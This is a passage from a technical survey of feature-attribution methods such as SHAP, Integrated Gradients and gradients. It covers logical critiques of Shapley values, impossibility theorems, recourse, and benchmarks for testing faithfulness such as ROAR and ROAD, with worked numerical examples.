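Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give scores to the network's biases as well as its features. For a ReLU network with biases bj,

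f(x) = Σ xi ∂f/∂xi + Σ bj ∂f/∂bj.

This equation is exact, and its slopes stay constant within each region. But when the network computes the running example as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), both features get zero at (1, 1), and the leading constant 1 gets all the credit. This would tell an auditor very little about what a refusal was based on. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the pixel and bias scores into a single map called FullGrad. They take absolute values and rescale each layer before adding the layers, so the map is no longer complete.

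### An objection from logic

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) raises a different objection, based on which sets of features are sufficient for a prediction. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the running example with features that are either 0 or 1, {x1} and {x2} are both minimal sufficient sets at (1, 1), so both features are relevant.

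One of Huang and Marques-Silva's classifiers behaves like a monitor with three sensors and a power switch. It raises an alarm (an output of 1) if the switch is on and exactly one sensor reads 0. Suppose the switch is on and all three sensors read 1, so there is no alarm. These three readings guarantee no alarm whether the switch is on or off. If any one reading is free to change, an alarm is possible. The three sensors are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and the switch is irrelevant.

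Huang and Marques-Silva calculate the Shapley values with the same removal rule as Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which treats all values of an unknown feature as equally likely. The table gives the average output, which is the probability of an alarm.

| Sensors known to read 1 | Switch unknown | Switch known to be on | What the switch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
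| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, the switch is equally likely to come after 0, 1, 2 or 3 sensors, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each sensor. So the irrelevant switch has the largest score in absolute value.

The choice of averaging doesn't cause this. With a fixed all-zero baseline, the switch scores 1/4 and each sensor −1/12. IG gives the same scores if a network computes the function as x4(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 − 3x1x2x3), where x4 is the switch. The plain gradient of that formula is 0 for the switch and −1 for each sensor, which matches the logical analysis here but not in the running example, where the gradient is zero for two relevant features.

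In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva also found the opposite problem, where a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero. Their model returns x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. At (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so x1 is relevant. Its Shapley value is zero because knowing x1 makes an output of 1 more likely when only x2 is already known, and less likely by the same amount when only x3 is known.

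In the later paper, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there are classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. The problem therefore isn't limited to tiny examples, but the proof doesn't show how often it affects trained models. They also give lower bounds on the number of Boolean functions with related problems. As a share of all Boolean functions, these bounds approach zero as the number of features grows, although they describe the bounds as loose.

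None of these examples breaks Shapley's axioms. Huang and Marques-Silva quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's assurance that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. That assurance rests on the dummy axiom, which covers only features that never change v. The switch is irrelevant to this prediction, but it matters to the function as a whole and changes v in three of the four rows of the table.

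### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, keep the Shapley formula and change the value function to

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

For the monitor, v is 1 only when S contains all three sensors, so each sensor scores 1/3 and the switch scores 0. With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Relabeling the classes doesn't change the scores, and the method works for classes that aren't numbers. For a model with a numerical output, a prediction counts as unchanged if it stays within a tolerance the user chooses.

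Another of their examples shows the need for a correction even more clearly. A model with two binary features returns 1 whenever x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, it returns 1.5 when x2 is 1 and −0.5 when x2 is 0. At (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output, yet the standard scores are 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. Learning that x1 is 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if x2 is unknown, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if x2 is known to be 1, so the two effects cancel. The corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples for continuous models, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

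A defender of the standard scores can reply that these scores measure how far learning a feature's value moves the average output, whereas the corrected scores measure how much fixing a feature helps to guarantee the prediction. If an engineer knows nothing about the monitor, learning that the switch is on doubles the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8, so a positive score for the switch is correct by the first measure. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge a similar reply to earlier logical criticisms of explanation methods, that some methods aim to rank features by importance and don't look for sufficient sets.

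This reply successfully defends the calculation, but it doesn't justify reading the scores as reasons for a particular prediction, as many people do. A ranking that puts the switch first would mislead an engineer who wants to know why the alarm stayed silent, since the alarm would have stayed silent with the switch in either position.

The two kinds of score often rank features very differently. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores, on 11 datasets. They ranked SHAP's scores by absolute value and measured the overlap between the two tools' top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris data, 0.31 for a logistic regression on census data, and 0.00 for a neural network on handwritten digits. They conclude that the tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for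 the iris data. The disagreement also can't show which tool is better, because the two estimate different quantities.

The corrected scores also have drawbacks. Sufficiency is all or nothing, so a set of features that fixes the prediction in all but one case in a million has a value of 0, the same as an empty set. The scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down, or by how much.

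Checking sufficiency is also very slow for complex models, so for these nuSHAP uses only a sample of inputs. A set of feature values then counts as sufficient if every sampled input with those values has the same prediction. When the sample is the training data, nuSHAP has the same weakness as conditional removal based on exact matches, which is that all the features get the same score if no other record shares any of an applicant's values.

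## Can a score tell you what happens if a feature is changed?

The model f(x) = 4x(1 − x) has one feature. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. At x = 0.75 the output is 0.75. With a baseline of 0, IG and the Shapley value both give x a score of +0.75, because completeness requires the only feature's score to equal the whole change in the output. But the slope at 0.75 is −2, so raising x lowers the output.

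The score of +0.75 correctly measures how much the output rises when x moves from 0 to its input value of 0.75. It doesn't measure the effect of increasing x further, and someone who reads it as "more of this feature means a higher output" has the direction wrong.

### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. They treat reading a score as a hypothesis test. A user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether slightly higher debts would raise the refusal score. The user looks at the list of scores and answers by some rule, which may involve chance. Two numbers describe the rule:

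- Sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering yes, among all the models for which yes is correct.
- Specificity is its lowest probability of answering no, among all the models for which no is correct.

A perfect rule has 1 for both. A coin toss has 0.5 for both, and a rule that ignores the scores and answers yes 90% of the time has 0.9 and 0.1. Guessing therefore always makes the specificity equal to 1 minus the sensitivity. The theorem is that if the scores come from a complete and linear method, then for every rule

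specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here, a method is "linear" if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = g1(x1) + … + gn(xn), feature i gets the score that the method would give to gi alone. The usual linearity and dummy axioms together imply this. If the method is also complete, feature i's score in such a model must be gi(xi) minus the average of gi over the baseline. IG and SHAP with marginal removal are both complete and linear in this sense. Conditional removal can break linearity by crediting a feature for its correlations, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but that is no reason to expect conditional scores to do better.

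The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not restrict its behaviour elsewhere. Piecewise-linear functions are enough, and ReLU networks can represent them. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. Otherwise, changing the model outside that neighbourhood would not affect the scores.

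The proof uses that freedom to build two models with the same scores and opposite behaviour. Suppose xi is 1, the baseline is 0, and the question concerns values between 0.9 and 1.1. In that range, one model has gi = xi − 1, which rises with xi, and the other has gi = 1 − xi, which falls. Both equal 0 at the input. Below 0.9, each function runs in a straight line to −0.5 at the baseline, the first from −0.1 and the second from 0.1. The feature therefore scores 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 in both models.

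If the two models are otherwise identical, their predictions and full lists of scores are the same, so any rule based on these must answer yes with the same probability p for both. The rule's sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which proves the theorem. The argument works for any target score, not just 0.5, so trusting only large scores doesn't help.

### Tangents and chords

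The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The proof also shows why the gradient can do better, since altering the model somewhere between the input and the baseline doesn't change the slope at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that if this slope isn't zero, its sign correctly gives the direction in which the prediction moves for small enough changes to the feature.

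How small the change must be depends on how quickly the slope changes. If the slope at the input is m, and the slope never changes by more than K per unit, then m predicts the right direction for any change smaller than 2|m|/K. For 4x(1 − x) at 0.75, m is −2 and K is 8, so the limit is 0.5. The table compares the actual changes with two predictions. One uses the slope, and the other uses a rate of 1 per unit, which is the score of +0.75 divided by the distance of 0.75 over which it was computed.

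| x moves from 0.75 to | Actual change in output | Predicted from the slope | Predicted from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.39 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| 0.7 | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −0.75 | +1.50 | −0.75 |

The slope predicts the effect of short moves well and long moves badly. The score gives the wrong direction for the change in output in every row except the last, where it is exact because the move goes back to the baseline. The slope gives the tangent to the curve at the input, while the score gives the chord that joins the input to the baseline.

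Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all work this way. Each one fits a linear model to the original model, and they differ in where they look for a fit and in how they measure it. Plain gradients match the model's slopes in a vanishingly small region around the input, and SmoothGrad matches them in a cloud of noisy copies. IG matches slopes along the line from zero to the input. KernelSHAP's regression matches outputs instead, on copies of the input with some features switched off. (DeepLIFT, the method on which DeepSHAP builds, and FullGrad don't fit the scheme.)

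Their "no free lunch" theorem follows from this. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over the whole input space. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least d. For 4x(1 − x) between 0 and 1, the best straight line is the constant 0.5, which misses by 0.5 at both ends and in the middle, so every linear explanation of that model is wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first naming a neighbourhood. As a minimum standard for choosing a method, they propose that some setting of it should recover the original model exactly when that model is linear.

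### Tests on trained networks

A user who wants to know about changes near the input might therefore expect gradients to beat SHAP and IG. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 test examples. The first task, recourse, was to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the output. The second was to find spurious features by determining whether the output responds to a feature that ought not to matter.

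SHAP and IG were close to chance almost throughout. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, as one would expect, because all three measure how the model behaves near the input. LIME does this by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the input. On images, every method was near chance, including the gradients. The slopes of image networks can change over very short distances, so a gradient would be correct only for changes too small to matter.

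These results count against using SHAP and IG to predict what happens when a feature is changed. On this evidence, the sign of a SHAP score is a poor basis for telling an applicant whether to raise or lower a feature, and such recourse is one of the main reasons for explaining a decision to the person it affects. The results don't show that the scores mismeasure what each feature contributed relative to the baseline, since neither task tested that.

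### Is the worst case too harsh?

One objection to the theorem is that it defines sensitivity and specificity by the worst model in the class. The proof uses models constructed to bend exactly where the argument requires, and a bank's credit model may not behave that way.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider average performance as well as the worst case, and scores can fail on average even for a simple model. Suppose the model is wx, the baseline averages 0, and x is negative as often as it is positive. The score is w times x, so its sign matches the sign of the slope for only half of the inputs. Dividing the score by x gives the correct slope, w, because the model is a straight line and its average slope between 0 and x is the same as its slope at x. In the opening example, the same division gives +1, but the slope is −2.

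How much a score reveals therefore depends on what the user already knows about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by starting with the set of models the user considers possible. Learning the prediction at one input rules out some of these models, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The paper calls an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that it excludes a pattern of predictions that the first prediction alone had left possible.

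| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, and even those with a limit on the slope | Functions with a limit on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP with marginal removal | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |

The argument about gradients resembles the proof of the theorem, except that the function is bent right beside the input. A tiny wiggle there can give the function any slope at the input without changing its values at the sampled points. Günther and colleagues show that even an almost linear function can have a gradient that doesn't reflect its true trend if such wiggles are allowed.

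SHAP can also be fooled, even though it uses inputs far from the one it explains. Its scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample in leaves small enough to exclude all of those inputs, and its outputs elsewhere can then be chosen to produce the desired scores. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so at a fixed depth this works only for samples up to a limited size.

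An explanation counts as "informative" if it rules out even a single pattern with a small probability. The result for limited depth covers a sum of 500 trees of depth 6, because that sum is equivalent to one tree of depth 3,000 at most. But the class of trees of that depth is so large that an explanation might exclude almost nothing of interest.

Correlated features can make SHAP scores uninformative about real predictions, even when the class of models is small. Günther and colleagues give an example with two features that always have the same value and a model that is constant on each cell of a grid. Marginal removal runs the model on cells where no data ever fall. Changing the model on those cells can produce any SHAP scores without changing any real prediction.

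Scores can also fail for simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a linear attribution cannot represent some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. It contrasts this impossibility result with the one by Bilodeau and colleagues, whose proof relies on functions with many linear pieces. The running example has only one bend, and its scores of 0.5 fail to predict what happens when either feature is removed.

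The objection partly applies to the theorem. If a user has good reason to think a model is smooth or shallow, the worst case may never arise, and gradients in particular become useful. The objection applies much less to the experiments, where SHAP and IG did little better than chance on networks that nobody had designed to defeat an explanation method.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state their question exactly, then change the feature, run the model again and look at the output. To find out what would happen if the applicant's debts fell below the limit, a user needs only one extra model evaluation and no attribution method.

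Broader questions cost more. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the refusal score falls when several features change at random within a given range. With n random changes, the observed share is within ε of the true share with probability at least

1 − 2exp(−2nε²).

With 738 evaluations, the error is at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features the model has. KernelSHAP can need far more evaluations to explain one prediction of a large image model.

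Being certain that no change in the range would help takes much more computation. Trying every combination of ten values per feature takes 1,000 evaluations for three features and ten billion for ten. Even then, the output could dip between two tested values unless there is a limit on how fast it can change. Assuming such a limit makes a finite search conclusive, and the same smoothness assumption makes gradients informative.

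Direct querying, like marginal removal, can use unrealistic inputs. An applicant who pays off a debt may have less in savings, so to find the model's prediction for that applicant after the payment, you have to work out which inputs would change together and edit them all.

Querying the model with changed inputs still requires choosing which changes to test. A photograph has far too many pixels to test every change of every size, whereas one pass of backpropagation gives the slope for every pixel. Scores can therefore help decide which features to query first, provided that the final conclusion about a feature's effect comes from the query.

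### Scores as advice

People who want a decision changed have a precise question, and a separate literature on counterfactual explanations addresses it. A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that gets a different prediction, such as the same application with smaller debts. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that, unlike SHAP scores, a counterfactual does not have to add up to the output, and that a single counterfactual shows which features to modify without ranking them.

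*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) tries to combine the two. A Shapley value doesn't show whether to raise or lower a feature, so the paper attaches an arrow to each score. The arrow points up if the applicant's value is below the average among the counterfactuals, and down if it is above. This works when the counterfactuals all lie on one side of the applicant's value. But suppose the output is again 4x(1 − x), and an applicant at the peak, x = 0.5, wants a lower output. Moving x in either direction would help. If the counterfactuals are at 0.1 and 0.9, though, their average is 0.5, so there is no arrow.

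Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method of scoring features can be both recourse sensitive and continuous for every model. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person could get a good enough result with a change within their reach, the scores point towards such a change. It is continuous if the scores don't jump when the input changes slightly. Continuity seems only fair, since two nearly identical applicants should get similar advice.

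Their proof idea can be shown with f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by up to 2. Above x = 0.75, only a move to the right achieves this, so the score must be positive. Below −0.75, only a move to the left does, so the score must be negative. Between these values, a move in either direction can work, but a score that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere, and a zero score indicates neither direction.

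SmoothGrad's score for this function is 2x, which is zero at x = 0. IG fails differently on f(x) = exp(−x²) with a baseline of 0. Its score is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone who wants to lower the output might take a negative score as a reason to lower x. That works if x is already negative, but if x is 1, lowering it to 0.5 raises the output from 0.37 to 0.78.

Fokkema and colleagues also give a more practical example, inspired by van Erven's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. A program accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, every method they tried gives a map with the same value everywhere, so changing the picture as the map suggests would not change the contrast. Darkening the background would have fixed the picture. If the program squares the difference in brightness,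 the slope is zero when the person and background are equally bright, which is when the person most needs help.

If an explanation can't have both continuity and recourse, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, since the explanation's purpose is recourse. A nearest counterfactual always provides recourse when it is within reach, and under mild conditions it jumps only where two or more counterfactuals are equally near. They also suggest giving people the whole set of options instead of a single list of scores, which removes the need to pass through zero. Offering the whole set seems better for a lender, because the applicant is more likely than the lender to know which of two changes is practical.

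### Changing features inside a language model

All the tests so far changed a model's inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, changed features inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a list of 32,768 numbers, most of them zero. Each number is a feature and is intended to stand for a single concept.

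They then trained two small classifiers, or probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. SHAP, IG and gradient × input scored how much each feature contributed to the probe's output. To check the scores, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

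The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the shifts over 116 features. Importance uses their absolute values, and direction uses their signed values.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG, gradient × input (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural | IG | 0.28 | −0.05 |
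| Neural | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP and IG agreed moderately with the interventions about which features matter, but hardly at all about whether those features raise or lower the prediction. None of the direction results for SHAP, IG or gradient × input was statistically significant. For the neural probe, the three methods agreed with one another much better than with the interventions, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

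The linear probe's weights, which are its gradient, did predict direction. That fits the contrast between tangents and chords, but the averaging in this test also put SHAP at a disadvantage. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, that average equals the weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly chance and can flip the score's sign at random, and a correlation near zero was to be expected.

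Scores for individual sentences avoid that problem. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off the active features in 100 sentences, SHAP's correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, which is better but still weak. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences between the probe and GPT-2 rather than from SHAP. The scores explain the probe, but the interventions measure effects on GPT-2, which may use a feature differently. Even a perfect explanation of the probe could therefore fail to predict the interventions' effects.

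Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the text itself, so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They added a short clause with a sentiment word to some sentences and deleted the only sentiment word from others. They checked how well the scores identified the features that the edit had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP reached 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, even though the deletions moved GPT-2's preference in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that the effect of deleting a word is spread over many features, each of which changes too little for the scores to identify.

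## How can faithfulness be tested when the right answer is unknown?

When a network is too large to check by hand, researchers change the input or the network and see whether the result fits the scores. Their choice of change can determine which method appears most faithful.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features in order of score, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the scores are right, the output should fall quickly. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, summarise the curve by its average,

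(1/L) Σ f(x without its k highest-scoring features), with k running from 1 to L,

where L is the largest number of features removed. A low average is good. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds features, again highest first, so there a high average is good.

Both tests use only the order of the scores, and both make large changes to the input, which favours methods that compare the input with a baseline. One example is the linear model 2x1 + x2 at (1, 5), where setting a feature to 0 removes it. The gradient is (2, 1), so a deletion test that follows the gradient removes x1 first, and the output falls from 7 to 5. IG and the Shapley value both give (2, 5), so the test removes x2 first, and the output falls to 2. The gradient therefore scores worse on this test, even though it gives the slopes exactly.

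Features that can substitute for each other cause a different problem. Suppose the running example has a third feature, x3, that the model ignores, and the input is (1, 1, 1). A correct ranking puts x3 last.

| Order, highest score first | Output after deleting 1, 2, 3 features | Deletion average | Output after inserting 1, 2, 3 features | Insertion average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
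| x1, x3, x2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |

The first deletion never changes the output, so x1 looks as unimportant as x3. Only the second deletion separates the correct ranking from the others. A test that stops early can miss this difference, and Gevaert and colleagues stop after at most 15% of the pixels to avoid unnatural images. Insertion stops being informative once x1 is present, because the output is already 1, so it can't detect that the second ranking puts an unused feature above x2. The gradient is zero for all three features, so its ranking is arbitrary, and so is its test result.

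For images, the larger worry is that the network wasn't trained on pictures with pixels removed. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on the altered pictures reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there. Most of the fall came from the pictures being unlike the first network's training data, and a deletion curve can't separate that effect from the loss of important pixels.

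Replacing pixels with grey can create evidence for a wrong answer. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) searched for the pixels of a bird photograph that would best support the label "frog", which the network had given a probability below 1 in 100,000. The resulting map had an insertion average of about 0.71 for "frog", not far below the 0.90 for a "bird" map. The position of the grey pixels can act as a signal, so a high insertion average does not prove that the visible pixels caused the original prediction.

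Gupta and colleagues therefore test a method on other labels too. If f(x, a) is the network's probability for label a, and A is the insertion average of the map for that label, they want

α f(x, a) ≤ A ≤ f(x, a) / β,

with α and β as close to 1 as possible. The left side is the usual requirement that a map should support what the network predicts. The right side, which they call soundness, is the requirement that it should not support anything else.

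### Correlation and infidelity

Deletion and insertion ignore the sizes of the scores. Sensitivity-n, which Gevaert and colleagues also use, removes many random groups of n features and records how much the output drops each time. It then calculates the correlation, across groups, between these drops and the summed scores of the removed features. Faithfulness correlation works in nearly the same way, replacing random groups of a fixed size with baseline values.

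In the three-feature example, the Shapley scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Removing one feature at a time (n = 1) never lowers the output, so the correlation can't be calculated. With n = 2, removing x1 and x2 lowers the output by 1, and removing either one together with x3 lowers it by 0. The summed scores for these pairs are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which correlate perfectly with the drops. But for two of the pairs, the scores predict a drop of 0.5 and the output doesn't change. Correlation only measures whether larger sums go with larger drops, so it can't detect this error.

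On large images, removing a few scattered pixels barely changes the output, and noise can hide any relationship between that change and the pixels' scores. Gevaert and colleagues removed whole segments of the image instead, which gave clearer results on high-dimensional data.

Infidelity does penalise errors of size. Let e be a random change to the input and s the scores. The formula that Kowsar and colleagues use is

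E[(Σ ei si − (f(x) − f(x − e)))²],

the average squared gap between the drop that the scores predict and the actual drop. Lower is better. The result depends heavily on how one draws e, as the two-feature running example shows at (1, 1).

| Change to the input | Gradient, (0, 0) | IG and Shapley value, (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise on each feature, standard deviation 0.15 | about 0 | 0.011 |
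| Setting x1, x2 or both to zero, equally often | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The model, input, scores and formula are the same in both rows, but the gradient wins the first and loses the second.

### Tests that favour their own method

Both results in the table can be explained mathematically. For normal noise, infidelity is lowest when feature i's score is the average of ei × (f(x) − f(x − e)), divided by the variance of the noise. By Stein's lemma, a standard identity for the normal distribution, this equals the average slope over noisy copies of the input, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks, this average approaches the plain gradient.

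If each change sets a group of features to their baseline values, and the groups are weighted as in KernelSHAP, then minimising infidelity is the same regression that KernelSHAP solves. Among scores that add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, none has lower infidelity than the Shapley values for that baseline. The first test therefore favours gradients by design and the second favours SHAP, so neither can show which method is more faithful.

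Chen and colleagues' loan experiment was circular in this way. Gupta and colleagues describe a more direct form of circularity. Some recent methods search for the map that scores best on a masking test, and they greatly outperform older axiom-based methods, including Shapley values, on that test. This shows that the search worked, but it is weak evidence that the maps are better in any other respect.

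A circular test can still be the right one. If a lender wants to know what happens when it replaces an applicant's data with population averages, scores built for that replacement are appropriate. But it would be a mistake to present the method that does best on this test as more faithful in general. A researcher can learn more by choosing a change to the inputs that suits the question before looking at the methods, or by using a change that none of the methods was built on.

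Small details of a study can also remove a method's built-in advantage on a metric. Kowsar and colleagues measured infidelity with normally distributed noise, which should favour SmoothGrad. But they first rescaled every map from 0 to 1, which discards the signs and units that infidelity depends on. This may be why infidelity hardly differed between methods.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with unfamiliar pictures. It has four steps:

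1. Use the method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Since the new network has learned from pictures with holes, a fall in accuracy should mean that the holes removed information. A larger fall therefore indicates a better method.

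This test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets, at removal levels from 10% to 90%, and trained five networks for each combination. As controls, they also removed random pixels and the pixels that an edge detector picked out. The table shows the accuracy left after removing 90% of the pixels.

| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
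| None | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% |
| Highest edge-detector values | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| Highest gradients | 66.8% | 78.4% |
| Highest IG scores | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| Highest SmoothGrad-Squared scores | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Highest VarGrad scores | 10.4% | 15.7% |

Removing the pixels with the highest gradients or IG scores lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Removing those ranked highest by ordinary SmoothGrad lowered it even less on Food-101, leaving accuracy at 83.1%. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, picked out pixels whose removal lowered accuracy far more than random removal did.

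The worse-than-random result is partly due to how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used signed scores, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient came last, even though altering it would have changed the output a lot. When they squared the scores first, gradients and IG did slightly better than random. That is still a poor result, but it no longer suggests that the maps rank important pixels below unimportant ones.

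Shapley-style methods were not part of this comparison, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with both DeepSHAP and IG. With either method, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. DeepSHAP can give the same scores as IG even when the exact Shapley values differ, so this result is only weak evidence about Shapley values themselves.

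### What the retrained network can do

ROAR's main weakness is that it measures a retrained network instead of the one the scores explain. If a lender's model uses only x1 but x2 always agrees with it, the retrained model can use x2 instead, so accuracy does not fall when ROAR removes the feature that a correct map ranks first. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because, they argue, it measures which features are informative in the data, whereas attribution methods are supposed to show which features a particular model uses. Of the five meanings of influence, ROAR measures contribution to accuracy.

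Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features are a problem for ROAR. They recommend testing many removal levels, since accuracy should fall sharply once all the features in a redundant group are removed. They also warn that ROAR is unsuitable for simple rules such as "A or D" that ignore some redundant inputs, where a random ranking can beat the best possible one. They consider ROAR valid for deep networks, and argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network.

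*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that a better ROAR score does not always mean a method describes the model more accurately. The label equals x1 and does not depend on x2, but the model relies on x1 half the time and x2 the other half. An accurate method identifies whichever feature the model used. Since the label can still be predicted after x2 is removed, this method removes the information needed to predict it only half the time. A method that always selects x1, regardless of the model, removes that information every time and gets the better ROAR score.

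The shape of the removed area also matters. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each picture in a set of bird photographs. A retrained network was 62.0% accurate when they removed random pixels, but only 5.3% accurate when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice used any information about a model. Removing scattered pixels does little damage because neighbouring pixels have similar colours, while removing a rectangle can take out the whole bird.

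They then blurred the maps from several attribution methods, again without using the model. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Across the unblurred maps, a simple measure of each map's patchiness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these methods removed whole objects. It also complicates comparisons between Shapley and gradient methods. Shapley methods for images often score patches, while gradients score single pixels, so a removal test may partly compare the sizes of the regions removed.

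### ROAD: filling the holes instead of retraining

Removing the pixels that a map ranks highest can also make an accurate map look inaccurate. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. An accurate map marks the object for removal, but a network retrained on the altered pictures can still answer correctly from the position of the hole.

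To measure this leak, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only masks showing which pixels had been removed. With masks from one version of IG, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. Much of what ROAR measures can therefore come from the shape of the mask.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. The filled image looks ordinary enough for the original network to classify, so ROAD skips the retraining. It therefore tests the model that the scores explain, rather than a retrained one that could rely on other features.

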